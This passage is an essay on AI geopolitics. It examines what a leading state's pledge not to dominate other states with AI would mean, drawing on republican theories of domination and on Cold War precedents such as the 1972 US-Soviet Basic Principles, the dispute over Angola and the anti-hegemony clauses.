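# What would count as breaking a promise not to dominate other states with AI

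## What the pledge would promise and why rivals would want it

A non-domination pledge is a state's promise not to use superior artificial intelligence (AI) to impose its will on other states. The state in a position to make this promise is the AI-leading state, whose government and companies together hold the most capable AI systems. In 2026 that is the United States, and China is its nearest rival. Researchers have proposed several versions of the pledge, and a few government texts come close to parts of it.

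The pledge is meant to lower the risk of war. A state that expects a rival to gain far stronger AI may fear that the rival will then dictate terms to it. It may sabotage the rival's AI projects or attack outright while it still can. In international relations, a preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

Such a war can break out even if the stronger state means no harm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell's work on shifting power. Two states may know each other's strength and aims perfectly and still fail to strike a bargain, because the one gaining power cannot guarantee how it will behave later. A pledge is an attempt to give that guarantee. It can reassure a rival only if the rival could tell a breach from conduct that is merely unwelcome. Otherwise the rival must either treat every unfriendly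 act as proof that the pledge has been broken, or overlook acts that do break it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all others permanently. Using better AI to win a trade dispute would not meet that definition, nor would staying ahead for a year or two. Patell and Guest list the ways people imagine AI could give a state this advantage: new offensive or defensive weapons, devastating cyberattacks, and highly skilled influence operations. Some writers think these could together undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to respond to an attack by inflicting unacceptable damage.

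Nuclear weapons are also the main reason to doubt that a state leading in AI could dominate its nuclear-armed rivals. To do so, it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. A few surviving warheads could destroy several cities, so it would need to be almost certain of finding, disabling or intercepting nearly all of them. Patell and Guest write that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once, and they cite an analysis in which a researcher named Coates finds this unlikely.

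In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that the lead would come suddenly enough to give one state the chance to impose its rule. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that does thousands of tasks as well as people or far better, to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even where it brings real gains, scientists must still validate discoveries and factories must still make the goods.

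The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a similar view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state with AGI would need to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail.

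These are all forecasts about a fast-changing technology, and Mazarr concedes that his conclusion would change if there were a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence. But rivals act on what they believe, and governments have encouraged the belief that AI determines which states dominate. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen quote the second Trump administration's claim in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", and Vladimir Putin's 2017 warning that the leader in AI would rule the world.

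The fear can also be mutual. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Planners in Beijing could reasonably expect this and draw up the same plans against the United States.

It is less clear how strong the fear is today. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the contest as gradual and do not expect China to be at a profound disadvantage soon. Researchers differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low end and, at the high end, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The case for a pledge therefore rests on a danger that may grow as AI improves, but there is so far little direct evidence of it in either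 government's conduct.

### Restraint and trampling

Patell and Guest, who work at the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published the fullest treatment of such a promise in February 2026. They use *trampling* for the worst thing a rival might fear: that the United States would use an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's very survival. *Restraint* is their name for a strategy in which the United States decides not to pose such a threat, even if it comes to possess AI that would make trampling easy. Their definition leaves out other ways of calming a rival, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities or never building superintelligence at all. (Lonergan and Jensen use the same word for something else, a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad.)

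Patell and Guest admit that a promise of restraint would be hard to make believable in the worst case, where a rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. They think real rivals will be much less sure. A rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to dominate other states. A promise then only needs to keep the rival's fear below the point at which war looks worthwhile.

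A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this argument. Let *p* be the probability that a rival assigns to being trampled, *L* the harm it would suffer if trampled, and *C* the harm it would suffer from a preventive war. Assume the war would succeed. Striking looks worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so a rival that considers *L* ten times as large as *C* strikes whenever *p* is above 10 percent. *p* is the product of three probabilities: that the advantage is possible, that the United States gets it if possible, and that the United States uses it to trample if it gets it. A rival that puts each at 50 percent arrives at 12.5 percent, so it strikes. If a pledge persuades it to lower only the last probability to 35 percent, *p* falls to 8.75 percent and the rival waits. A rival that was certain of the first two would wait only if it put the last below 10 percent, so it would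 have to trust the pledge almost completely.

A rival that expects to catch up in AI, or to gain some other strength, needs the promise to last only until then.

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would gain by reassuring its adversaries, since a preventive war with a near-equal power would do it severe harm even if it won. An American critic might call such reassurance a concession, but in their view the United States would give up only the ability to dominate other states. They point to the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

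It is harder to say whose conduct the promise covers. Private companies, not the government, build the leading American AI systems. Patell and Guest answer that the government can buy what the companies make, as the Pentagon did with contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also not distinguish the companies from the government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A pledge that bound only the armed forces would not convince observers like these.

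Trampling is also much narrower than domination. A state could dictate another's trade policy, cut it off from advanced AI until it changed its laws, or tilt its elections, and the victim would still survive as a country. Patell and Guest's example of a public vow is wider than their definition. They suggest that the United States might promise to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other states' sovereignty, which is a state's authority to run its own affairs. States would disagree mostly about acts that threaten a state's sovereignty but not its survival. A promise that covered only survival would be easier to keep and to judge, but it would leave a rival exposed to nearly everything short of destruction.

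Mazarr starts from the wider fear of subjugation "in economic, technological, and military terms" and proposes two kinds of restraint. First, the United States and China could formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington could write this commitment into official doctrine and support it by being open about its posture. Second, both countries could show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that nobody thinks the United States will use them to subjugate others. The weaker side could give up sabotage in exchange for the stronger side giving up subjugation.

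In Mazarr's essay, however, only the promise about sabotage is a formal commitment. The stronger side would show its restraint mainly through its conduct, which is open to interpretation. If Mazarr is right that AI power will grow by small steps, subjugation could also come gradually, through a long series of acts none of which looks decisive. Observers would need an agreed way to tell which acts broke the promise. Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He treats them as a base for further confidence-building and puts more emphasis on making society resilient to attack.

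### Legal and political promises

The consequences of a breach depend on the kind of promise. If a pledge is legally binding, as a treaty is, breaking it is a wrongful act under international law. The injured state may demand that the wrongdoer stop and repair the damage. Under certain conditions, it may also take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful.

If the pledge is political, like most summit statements, breaking it gives other states no legal claim, although the same act may violate some other law. They can still protest, end their cooperation and trust the next promise less. These are real consequences, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader who benefited the country by breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

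A state can bind itself without a treaty. The leading authority for this is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). In May 1973 Australia asked the Court, the United Nations' main judicial body, to declare that further French atmospheric nuclear tests over the South Pacific would be inconsistent with international law, and to order France to stop. France replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings. According to the Court's summary of a parallel case brought by New Zealand, French officials said publicly during 1974 that France would end atmospheric testing once it had completed that year's series.

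The International Court of Justice decided that these statements had settled the dispute, so it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. It held that a unilateral declaration creates a legal obligation when a state makes it publicly and intends to be bound by it. *Word Made Law*, a 1975 comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes the Court as saying that the state need not receive anything in return and that no other state has to accept the declaration.

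Critics of the ruling include Alfred Rubin of the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, who questioned the rule but observed that statesmen could be expected to consult it whenever they considered declaring a future policy. A government that wants to avoid a legal obligation can respond by describing its pledge as political.

Under the Court's test, an American president could bind the United States by publicly vowing never to use AI to dominate other countries, if the intention to be bound was clear. China would not have to sign or promise anything. The vow would still bind only according to its terms. Those terms were unusually easy to apply in the French case, because everyone knew what an atmospheric nuclear test was and other countries could detect one. There is no comparable agreement about what counts as dominating a country. The Court also said that statements limiting a state's own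 freedom of action should be read restrictively, so a vague vow might not commit the United States to much.

### What governments have promised so far

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which name the forbidden act in advance, and standards, which state a general test for someone to apply case by case. Official statements about AI include something close to each, but none of the recent US-China agreements deals with domination.

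Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington that September. The September summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. According to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council kept the older term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

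The channel addresses accidents and misunderstandings. It does not limit what either state may do with better AI, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

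The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a rule because it forbids a particular act, but the two sides could still disagree about which operations are major and how much a person must do to be involved. It also does not protect a country that fears domination, because a human commander can order an AI-assisted attack without breaking it.

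The two governments may not describe the agreement in the same way. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes Xi urging both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention an agreement on military operations.

The closest official wording to a non-domination pledge is in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it, the Chinese government opposes using AI for manipulating public opinion, intervening in other countries' internal affairs or "jeopardizing the sovereignty of other states". The phrase about sovereignty sets a general standard, so it could cover a cyberattack, a trade embargo or a method nobody has yet invented, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But it does not settle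 whether any particular act jeopardises sovereignty, and each government would judge that for itself.

It is also doubtful that the Initiative is a legally binding promise. China presents its points as suggestions to all countries, and says what it opposes without undertaking to refrain from it. That is weak evidence of the intention to be bound that the Court looked for in 1974. The text also does not single out the state with the strongest AI, although Chinese officials have since come closer to addressing that subject. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not be "owned by major countries".

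In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also opposes obstructing other countries' AI development through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. China's text appears to condemn such measures. AsiaOne reported that Bessent expected "the proper chip restrictions" to be in place and that he described American policy towards China as reducing risk without cutting economic ties.

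## What it means for one state to dominate another

Washington can defend its restrictions on chip exports as ordinary competition while Beijing condemns them as domination. Settling such a dispute requires a definition of domination. The most exact definitions come from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them.

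The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit led a revival of this tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they wanted to correct the liberal idea, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. For republicans, domination means holding unchecked power to interfere with another, whether or not one uses it.

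### Pettit's and Lovett's definitions

On the standard definition, which Pettit gave in 1997, one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make (Wood 2015, *Republican International Relations*).

*Interference* can mean removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, or misrepresenting it. A naval blockade of a port removes the option of trading by sea, while a tariff leaves that option open but makes it more expensive. A government that gives its neighbour forged intelligence misrepresents the neighbour's options.

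Interference is *arbitrary* when it depends only on the judgement of the party interfering, and nothing forces that party to respect the other's interests. In Wood's account, a party is forced to respect those interests when it can expect a penalty for failing to. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled", because readers took "arbitrary" to mean unreasonable.

The phrase *certain choices* means that domination can be limited to one area of life. An employer may dominate workers on the job and have no power over them at home. Likewise, a state might dominate its neighbour in computing but not in defence.

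The political theorist Frank Lovett proposed three conditions for domination in 2010. The weaker party must depend on the relationship, which Lovett measures by how much it would lose by leaving. The other party must have more power. That power must also be arbitrary, meaning not "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge".

By 2022 Lovett had dropped the requirement of unequal power. Andreas Schmidt had pointed out that two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place each have an unchecked power to kill the other, so each dominates the other. By this reasoning, the United States and China already dominate each other because each can devastate the other with nuclear weapons, and equality in AI would not end that. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on each other's will without dominating each other, because the complaint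 against slaveholders and tyrants was always about unequal status. MacRae's view fits the purpose of a pledge better, since rivals fear that one state will pull far ahead.

Pettit and Lovett also disagree about which checks on power are good enough. Lovett imagines a powerful group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but its power is no longer arbitrary in Lovett's sense, so domination has decreased even though the society remains unjust. Pettit would want the people under that power to share control of it. Suppose a state that leads in AI published self-serving rules on who may use its best systems and let a neutral tribunal apply them. On Lovett's early account, this would reduce domination, whereas Pettit would ask how much control the other states had over the rules.

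### The kindly master

Republicans use the example of a kindly master to distinguish domination from interference. A slaveholder lets a slave choose his own work and never punishes him or gives him orders. Republicans say the slave is still not free, because his master could change his mind tomorrow and nobody would stop or punish him. The slave would be free if freedom were merely the absence of interference. He has good reason to flatter his master, but Wood adds that successful flattery would make his life easier without making him any freer.

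Interference can also occur without domination. A tax office takes people's money, but it does not dominate them if the law limits what it can take and they can contest its decisions. Wood quotes Pettit's test, which is that people should be able to regard an unwelcome decision as "just tough luck" and not as a sign of ill will.

A promise from the master would not solve the problem. Lovett argued in 2010 that the powerful cannot even reduce domination by regulating themselves. Pettit says the check must come from outside the powerful party, unless something internal disables that party as thoroughly as a deep-seated neurosis would. If they are right, a non-domination pledge that rests on the leading state's goodwill leaves other states in the slave's position, even if that goodwill is sincere.

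Some philosophers think this view gives too much weight to unused power. If Columbus had sailed around the Americas without landing, it would be odd to say that Europeans dominated the people there, though Europeans would have had the same weapons. Marilyn Friedman proposes that only actual or attempted arbitrary interference should count as domination. Victoria Costa objects that a woman who escapes her husband's interference by constantly placating him would then not be dominated. Her objection also applies to states, since a small country that clears its foreign policy with a powerful neighbour in advance may never be threatened.

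### Domination between states

Wood applies Pettit's definition to countries, using the example of a small republic that borders a much larger state with far more economic, military and political power. The larger state dominates the republic to the extent that it could interfere without penalty, even if it has no wish to. *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni, 2024) describes how such power works in practice. Multinational companies can get governments to keep labour standards low without threatening to leave, because the governments anticipate the threat. Ronzoni concludes that a country may be formally sovereign and free of open interference, and still not govern itself.

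Pettit extended the theory to states in *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010). His argument starts from individuals. If a state represents its people, an outside power that dominates the state also dominates them. Enroth writes in *On the Uses of Republican Theory* that Pettit wants states to agree on a set of basic international liberties that all of them can enjoy at once. A state could then tell which of its choices others must leave alone.

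However, Pettit gives only representative states a full claim to non-domination. These are mainly states that their people control through elections and other means, although a non-democratic state may qualify if it is effective and not oppressive. Pettit thinks it would be "madness" to treat an oppressive state's freedom from outside domination as an ideal, because that could license mass murder.

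Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, argues that every state should have a claim not to be dominated. Even under an oppressive government, a people keeps the fundamental power to decide how to constitute itself, and an outsider that dominates the state dominates the people in that respect. Gädeke rejects the defence that outside control may do the population more good than harm, because it treats domination as a single act with harms and benefits rather than a continuing relationship of power.

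This dispute affects whom the pledge would protect. Many people consider China's government oppressive, so on Pettit's account the pledge might not cover it. But the pledge is meant to prevent war, and it could hardly do that if it excluded the rival most able to start one. That is a practical reason to side with Gädeke, whatever one thinks of the philosophical argument.

Cécile Laborde puts more weight on the inequalities that make domination possible. In *Republicanism and Global Justice* (2013), she offers what she calls a preliminary sketch, in which republicans should curb the global inequalities behind "capability-denying domination". Enroth quotes an earlier version of the essay, in which Laborde links reducing large inequalities to "curbing or neutralizing the power of dominant states", so a promise of good behaviour would not be enough for her.

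In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that globalisation gives states, companies and other non-state actors new opportunities to dominate states. A country that relied on one foreign AI company could be at the mercy of that company even if the company's government had no hostile plans.

### Influence, leadership, hegemony and superiority

A state can affect another's choices, or be much stronger, without dominating it. The boundaries are easier to see in hard cases.

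*Influence* leaves the other state able to weigh what it hears and reject it. Suppose a finance ministry relies on the leading state's AI for advice on trade negotiations, including those with the leading state, and the advice has so far been honest. If the ministry can check the advice or get a second opinion, the leading state only has influence. If nobody in the country understands the subject well enough to notice a false answer, the leading state can misrepresent the ministry's options whenever it likes. It then dominates the ministry in those negotiations, much as the kindly master dominates the slave.

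*Leadership* requires that followers be able to leave. Suppose a leading state founds a medical alliance, shares AI-designed drugs with its members and sets the rules. Membership is voluntary, but no other source offers comparable drugs. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, observes that people who cannot otherwise meet their basic needs may reasonably accept domination to meet them, as workers do when they take sweatshop jobs. A government with a sick population could make the same choice. Its consent would be genuine, but the leader would still dominate it if the leader could expel it on a whim. A rival supplier or a fair procedure for expulsion would prevent that domination.

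*Hegemony* is harder to classify because scholars use the word in two senses. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* describes both. In the first, a state with preponderant resources supplies public goods to all the others. In the second, which goes back to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, hegemony is a form of domination that mixes coercion with consent. The ambiguity matters in practice because governments have renounced "hegemony" in past declarations.

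A hard case is a leader whose AI finds and repairs security flaws in every country's computers. If the leader publishes the repairs for anyone to install, they are a public good in the strict sense, because it cannot exclude anyone from using them. If it instead runs the protection as a service from its own data centres, it may be just as generous, but it would have the power to withhold protection and could switch off one country's defences during a quarrel.

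*Simple superiority* is the hardest to distinguish from domination. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would. If the mere ability to hurt people counts as domination, domination is everywhere and no longer worth complaining about. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". One solution is to ask what a person could do without being punished. In a town with working courts, the giant would be punished for assaulting anyone, so he does not dominate his neighbours.

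In the version of the giant example that involves states, one state's AI could find a way into a distant country's power grid within an hour. The two countries hardly trade, and the stronger one has no interest in the weaker. Whether this is domination depends on whether anyone could punish the stronger state for an attack. Nuclear weapons or strong allies would give the target some check on the stronger state's power, at least for very serious attacks. A threat of nuclear retaliation for a brief blackout is much less believable. The solution that worked for the giant relied on the town's courts, and states have no equally reliable protection against each other.

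### Three readings of the pledge

These distinctions allow at least three readings of a promise not to dominate:

- Under the *survival reading*, the leader promises not to threaten another state's existence. This corresponds to the promise not to trample other countries that Patell and Guest propose.
- Under the *coercion reading*, it promises not to take from other states the choices they are entitled to make for themselves.
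- Under the *power reading*, it promises not to hold unchecked power over other states at all.

Whether a state that grows peacefully dominates others depends heavily on which reading is used. Suppose two economies are the same size today, but AI lets one grow by 15 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. After ten years the first is three times as large as the second, and after twenty years nine times as large. Its government threatens no one, trades on the same terms as before and doesn't interfere in other states' affairs. It also refuses to let any outside body review or limit what it does.

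This state keeps the promise under the survival reading, because it endangers no country's existence. It also keeps the promise under the coercion reading. Its neighbours may start to consult it before they pass laws, because so many of their jobs now depend on its market, but it has not demanded this or taken any choice away from them. It has broken the promise under the power reading, because it could ruin several of these neighbours by closing its market, and nothing outside its own government would stop it.

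| What the AI-leading state does | Survival reading | Coercion reading | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a rival state, with impunity | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Threatens, with impunity, to black out a neighbour unless it changes its tax law | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Outgrows every rival, threatens no one and accepts no outside check | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Outgrows every rival and submits to effective outside checks | No breach | No breach | No breach |

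In the third case, the government broke its promise gradually, so the breach has no specific date. It did nothing in the twentieth year that it had not done in the first, but its power over other states grew a little every year as they came to depend on it. Its rivals could not point to an act that broke the promise and demand that the government reverse it. They could only argue about when the government had become too powerful, and it could answer that it had merely been successful.

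The coercion reading avoids this difficulty because it concerns acts. It also covers much more than survival, but it would let the peaceful giant become as powerful as it liked.

### The dilemma of capacity and conduct

The difficulty is general, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. A promise not to dominate limits either the power a state holds or the way it behaves.
2. If the promise limits power, a state breaks it by holding unchecked power over others, however well it behaves.
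3. A state with a large enough lead in AI holds such power.
4. The leader therefore breaks the promise simply by leading.
5. If the promise limits behaviour, the leader can keep it and still hold the power to impose its will later.
6. Rivals fear that power even while the leader behaves well, because its intentions may change.
7. A promise about behaviour therefore leaves in place the thing that rivals fear.

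If the leader is in breach from the start, its rivals can't infer anything about its plans from the breach, because a kind leader and a cruel one would both have broken the promise on the same day.

Patell and Guest give two reasons to take seriously the fear that a state's intentions will change. Governments and officials are replaced, and people may want different things once they have overwhelming power. An aggressive government could also behave well until its lead was secure and then break its word. A state's good conduct before it gains such a lead is therefore weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

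Weak evidence may be enough for a rival that doubts the leader will ever gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that evidence may grow with each year the leader keeps a promise about its behaviour. The second half of the dilemma is therefore most damaging when the rival is already sure the leader will gain such an advantage.

The first step of the argument is also too simple, because a state can promise to act to limit its own power. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantees* for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its adversaries, whatever it later wanted. A promise to take such an action concerns behaviour, so other states could ask whether the leading state had done it. If the action worked, it would also remove part of the capacity they fear. This comes close to Pettit's demand that something remove the option of interfering.

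### Whether institutions could check the leader

Republicans reply more generally that leading in AI need not mean holding unchecked power. A police force is stronger than any citizen, but it does not dominate citizens if courts can punish its abuses and the public has a say in its rules. Lovett names three ways to reduce domination: giving the weaker party more opportunities, making power less unequal, and constraining its use with effective and reliable rules. A state that leads in AI could help other countries find alternative suppliers, share some of its technology, or let an independent body rule on complaints against it. It could do the first and third without giving up its lead.

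Republicans disagree about how strong the international institutions would have to be. Wood considers two solutions. Either all nations become equally powerful, or they join under a global authority that protects the weak from the strong. Wood rejects equal power as undesirable and unachievable, and concludes that republicans must work towards a global state.

Most republicans do not want a world government. They doubt that people across the world could hold it to account, and they worry about how much power it would have. Ronzoni prefers institutions strong enough to keep states free of domination but too weak to take over their sovereign powers, and admits that this is "a very delicate balancing act".

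Laborde and Ronzoni, quoted by Lovett, write that supranational bodies often "amplify, rather than bind, interstate power", because powerful countries have shaped them to their own advantage and weak ones have little choice but to join. An international AI agency could easily have the same effect if it depended on the leading state for its computers and experts. Wood warns that rules leave domination in place if they are not consistently enforced.

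The leader's own courts and legislature are a partial substitute. They can stop a president from acting on impulse, which rivals might find reassuring. But foreigners do not vote for the legislature or appoint the judges. The philosopher Christopher McCammon calls power "deliberatively isolated" when its holders consult only their own sense of what should be done. Domestic checks can make a leader's power less isolated at home while still giving other countries no say in how it is used.

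The strongest doubt about outside checks is that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. A check works because others can punish a state for ignoring it, but no coalition could make this state comply with a tribunal's ruling. Damage to its reputation might not deter it either, since states usually punish broken promises in later dealings, and this one might no longer need anyone's cooperation. A global authority strong enough to overrule it would need a decisive advantage of its own, and the world would then need a way to check that authority.

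This objection does not apply to smaller leads. A state a few years ahead in AI still needs foreign markets, materials and allies, so other countries can punish it for abusing its position. If AI power grows gradually, as Mazarr expects, there may be time to build institutions while the leader still has reason to accept them. If the lead comes suddenly, there may be no time for this, and any checks would have to be in place beforehand, in a form the leader could not later undo.

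## How earlier vague pledges of restraint led to disputes

During the Cold War, rival powers made promises about as general as those in China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union renounced efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" over each other. In separate statements that year, the United States and China, then Japan and China, said they would not seek "hegemony". The governments did not define these terms and were soon arguing about what they had promised.

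### The Basic Principles of 1972

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972. Leaders on both sides described the document as a sort of charter for détente, the easing of Cold War tensions. The American Presidency Project's *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"* (1972) gives all twelve principles. In one of them, the two governments recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense, directly or indirectly, was inconsistent with avoiding confrontation and settling differences peacefully. They also agreed to do everything in their power to prevent conflicts that would increase international tensions, and said they claimed no special rights in world affairs.

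Taken literally, the words on unilateral advantage would have ended the Cold War, because almost any success of one superpower, from a new ally to a better missile, gave it an advantage at the other's expense. Neither government meant to give up the contest, so the words had to mean something narrower. But the document doesn't define the term, name any region or list forbidden acts, so the narrower meaning can't be worked out from the text. It provides for talks and for joint commissions to support cooperation, but gives no one the power to rule on a complaint. The last principle preserves each side's earlier obligations to other countries, so existing alliances stayed in place.

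According to the reference work American Foreign Relations, the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the United States accepted it without significant changes. The same work says the declaration "papered over" the conflicting interests central to the superpower contest.

Georgii Arbatov's *On Soviet-American Relations* (1973) sets out the Soviet reading. Arbatov, who directed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' institute for the study of the United States, published it in the Communist Party journal *Kommunist*. He welcomed the words on equality and unilateral advantage because they contrasted with the old American belief in "military superiority" and "positions of strength". On this reading, the promise mainly restrained the United States, which had long held the nuclear lead.

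Arbatov did not think the promise would end the contest between the two systems. He quoted Brezhnev as saying that the class struggle would continue in economics, politics and ideology, and that the aim was to keep it from leading to war. Arbatov also believed the global balance of forces was shifting towards socialism. A Soviet official who shared these views could see a communist victory in a third country as the normal course of history, and Soviet help for it as compatible with the Basic Principles.

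Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon and later became Secretary of State, put more weight on conduct in third countries. He said in 1976 that a great power must not use military intervention to gain a special position of influence, whatever its motives. Soviet leaders thought the promise had confirmed their equal status, while the Americans thought it had limited what Moscow would do abroad, so both governments could sincerely claim to be keeping it.

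The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to define "unilateral advantage" in June 1973, when they agreed on principles for further arms talks. The text in the United Nations treaty series shows that they repeated the phrase and again left it undefined.

### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Many Americans blamed Moscow for failing to stop its Arab allies from starting the war and for supporting them once it began. Moscow also had not explicitly warned Washington or asked for urgent consultations.

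The best basis for this complaint was the promise to do everything possible to prevent conflicts. However, the Basic Principles did not require either side to warn the other, and stated only that they were ready to exchange views "when necessary". Moscow could also point to the principle that preserved earlier obligations, since it had signed a friendship treaty with Egypt in 1971.

Nixon and Kissinger did not press the accusation. They had staked much of their reputation on détente and were trying to limit the damage to it at home. Their example is a reason not to treat a government's silence as evidence that a pledge has been kept.

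The Soviet leaders also protested repeatedly that Kissinger was leaving them out of the negotiations as he travelled between Middle Eastern capitals after the war. Egypt moved away from Moscow and towards Washington, and eventually made peace with Israel. The United States thus gained a large advantage at Soviet expense through diplomacy. Whether that broke the promise depended on whether "unilateral advantage" covered all gains or only those won by certain methods, and the two governments had never decided this.

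### Angola

The dispute over Angola was more open. The country became independent from Portugal in November 1975, during a civil war. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA). The United States backed two rival movements, which South Africa also supported.

At a news conference on 14 January 1976, Kissinger accused Moscow of breaking the promise not to seek unilateral advantage (Department of State, 1976). He said the Soviet Union had sent nearly $200 million worth of military equipment to Angola in nine months, as much as all other countries had sent to the rest of sub-Saharan Africa. Between 5,000 and 7,000 Cuban troops were also in Angola. He added that there had "never been any historic Soviet or Russian interest in that part of the world".

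The argument about historic interests has no basis in the Basic Principles. It would allow a superpower to act where it had long been active and forbid it to act anywhere new, which favours whichever state expanded first. It is also hard to reconcile with the promise that neither side would claim special rights. A Soviet official who took equality seriously could reply that Moscow had as much right as Washington to help its friends in Africa.

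The American record was also open to challenge. In hearings that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations published as *Angola* (1976), Senator Dick Clark cited reports that a White House committee had approved $300,000 for one of the MPLA's rivals in January 1975. The larger Soviet escalation came that March. Clark considered the sum small but was not sure that Moscow had seen it that way. He concluded that the question of who acted first was at least as hard to settle as the one about the chicken and the egg. Time magazine reported that the United States had put $25 million into Angola by the time of the dispute.

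The two governments even disagreed about the facts. American officials said Soviet warships were off the Angolan coast, and Moscow denied it. Kissinger conceded that the cruiser that had been heading south had since put into port in Guinea.

African states had no say in the argument, although the superpowers had promised to seek conditions in which all countries were free of outside interference. Clark quoted Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, who complained that the two powers were announcing the end of the Cold War in their own relations while "sowing the seeds of discord in Africa". A non-domination pledge between Washington and Beijing could have the same defect because the countries most exposed to domination might not be parties to it.

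When reporters asked Kissinger what would satisfy him in Angola, he gave terms far more exact than those in the Basic Principles. He wanted a ceasefire, the withdrawal of all foreign forces, including South Africa's, and an end to outside military intervention. He was willing to negotiate about modest arms shipments to a normal government. These terms could have served as a rule, but he announced them only after the troops had arrived.

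### The anti-hegemony clauses

Nixon and the Chinese leadership put the word "hegemony" into the Shanghai Communiqué at the end of his visit to China in February 1972. Each government said that it would not seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that it opposed any other country's efforts to establish it. Japan and China used the same wording that September, when they established diplomatic relations and agreed to negotiate a treaty of peace and friendship.

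The formula combined a promise of self-restraint, which resembles a non-domination pledge, with opposition to hegemony by others. The second part caused most of the trouble, because "hegemony" was China's usual charge against the Soviet Union, a former ally that had become a bitter enemy. Japan shared China's concern about Soviet power but did not want to take sides.

The Soviet leaders assumed the clause was about them and tried to keep it out of the treaty. According to a comment of 15 August 1978 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, observers saw Soviet naval manoeuvres off the Japanese island of Hokkaido, and Soviet treatment of Japanese fishermen, as attempts to stop Japan from signing.

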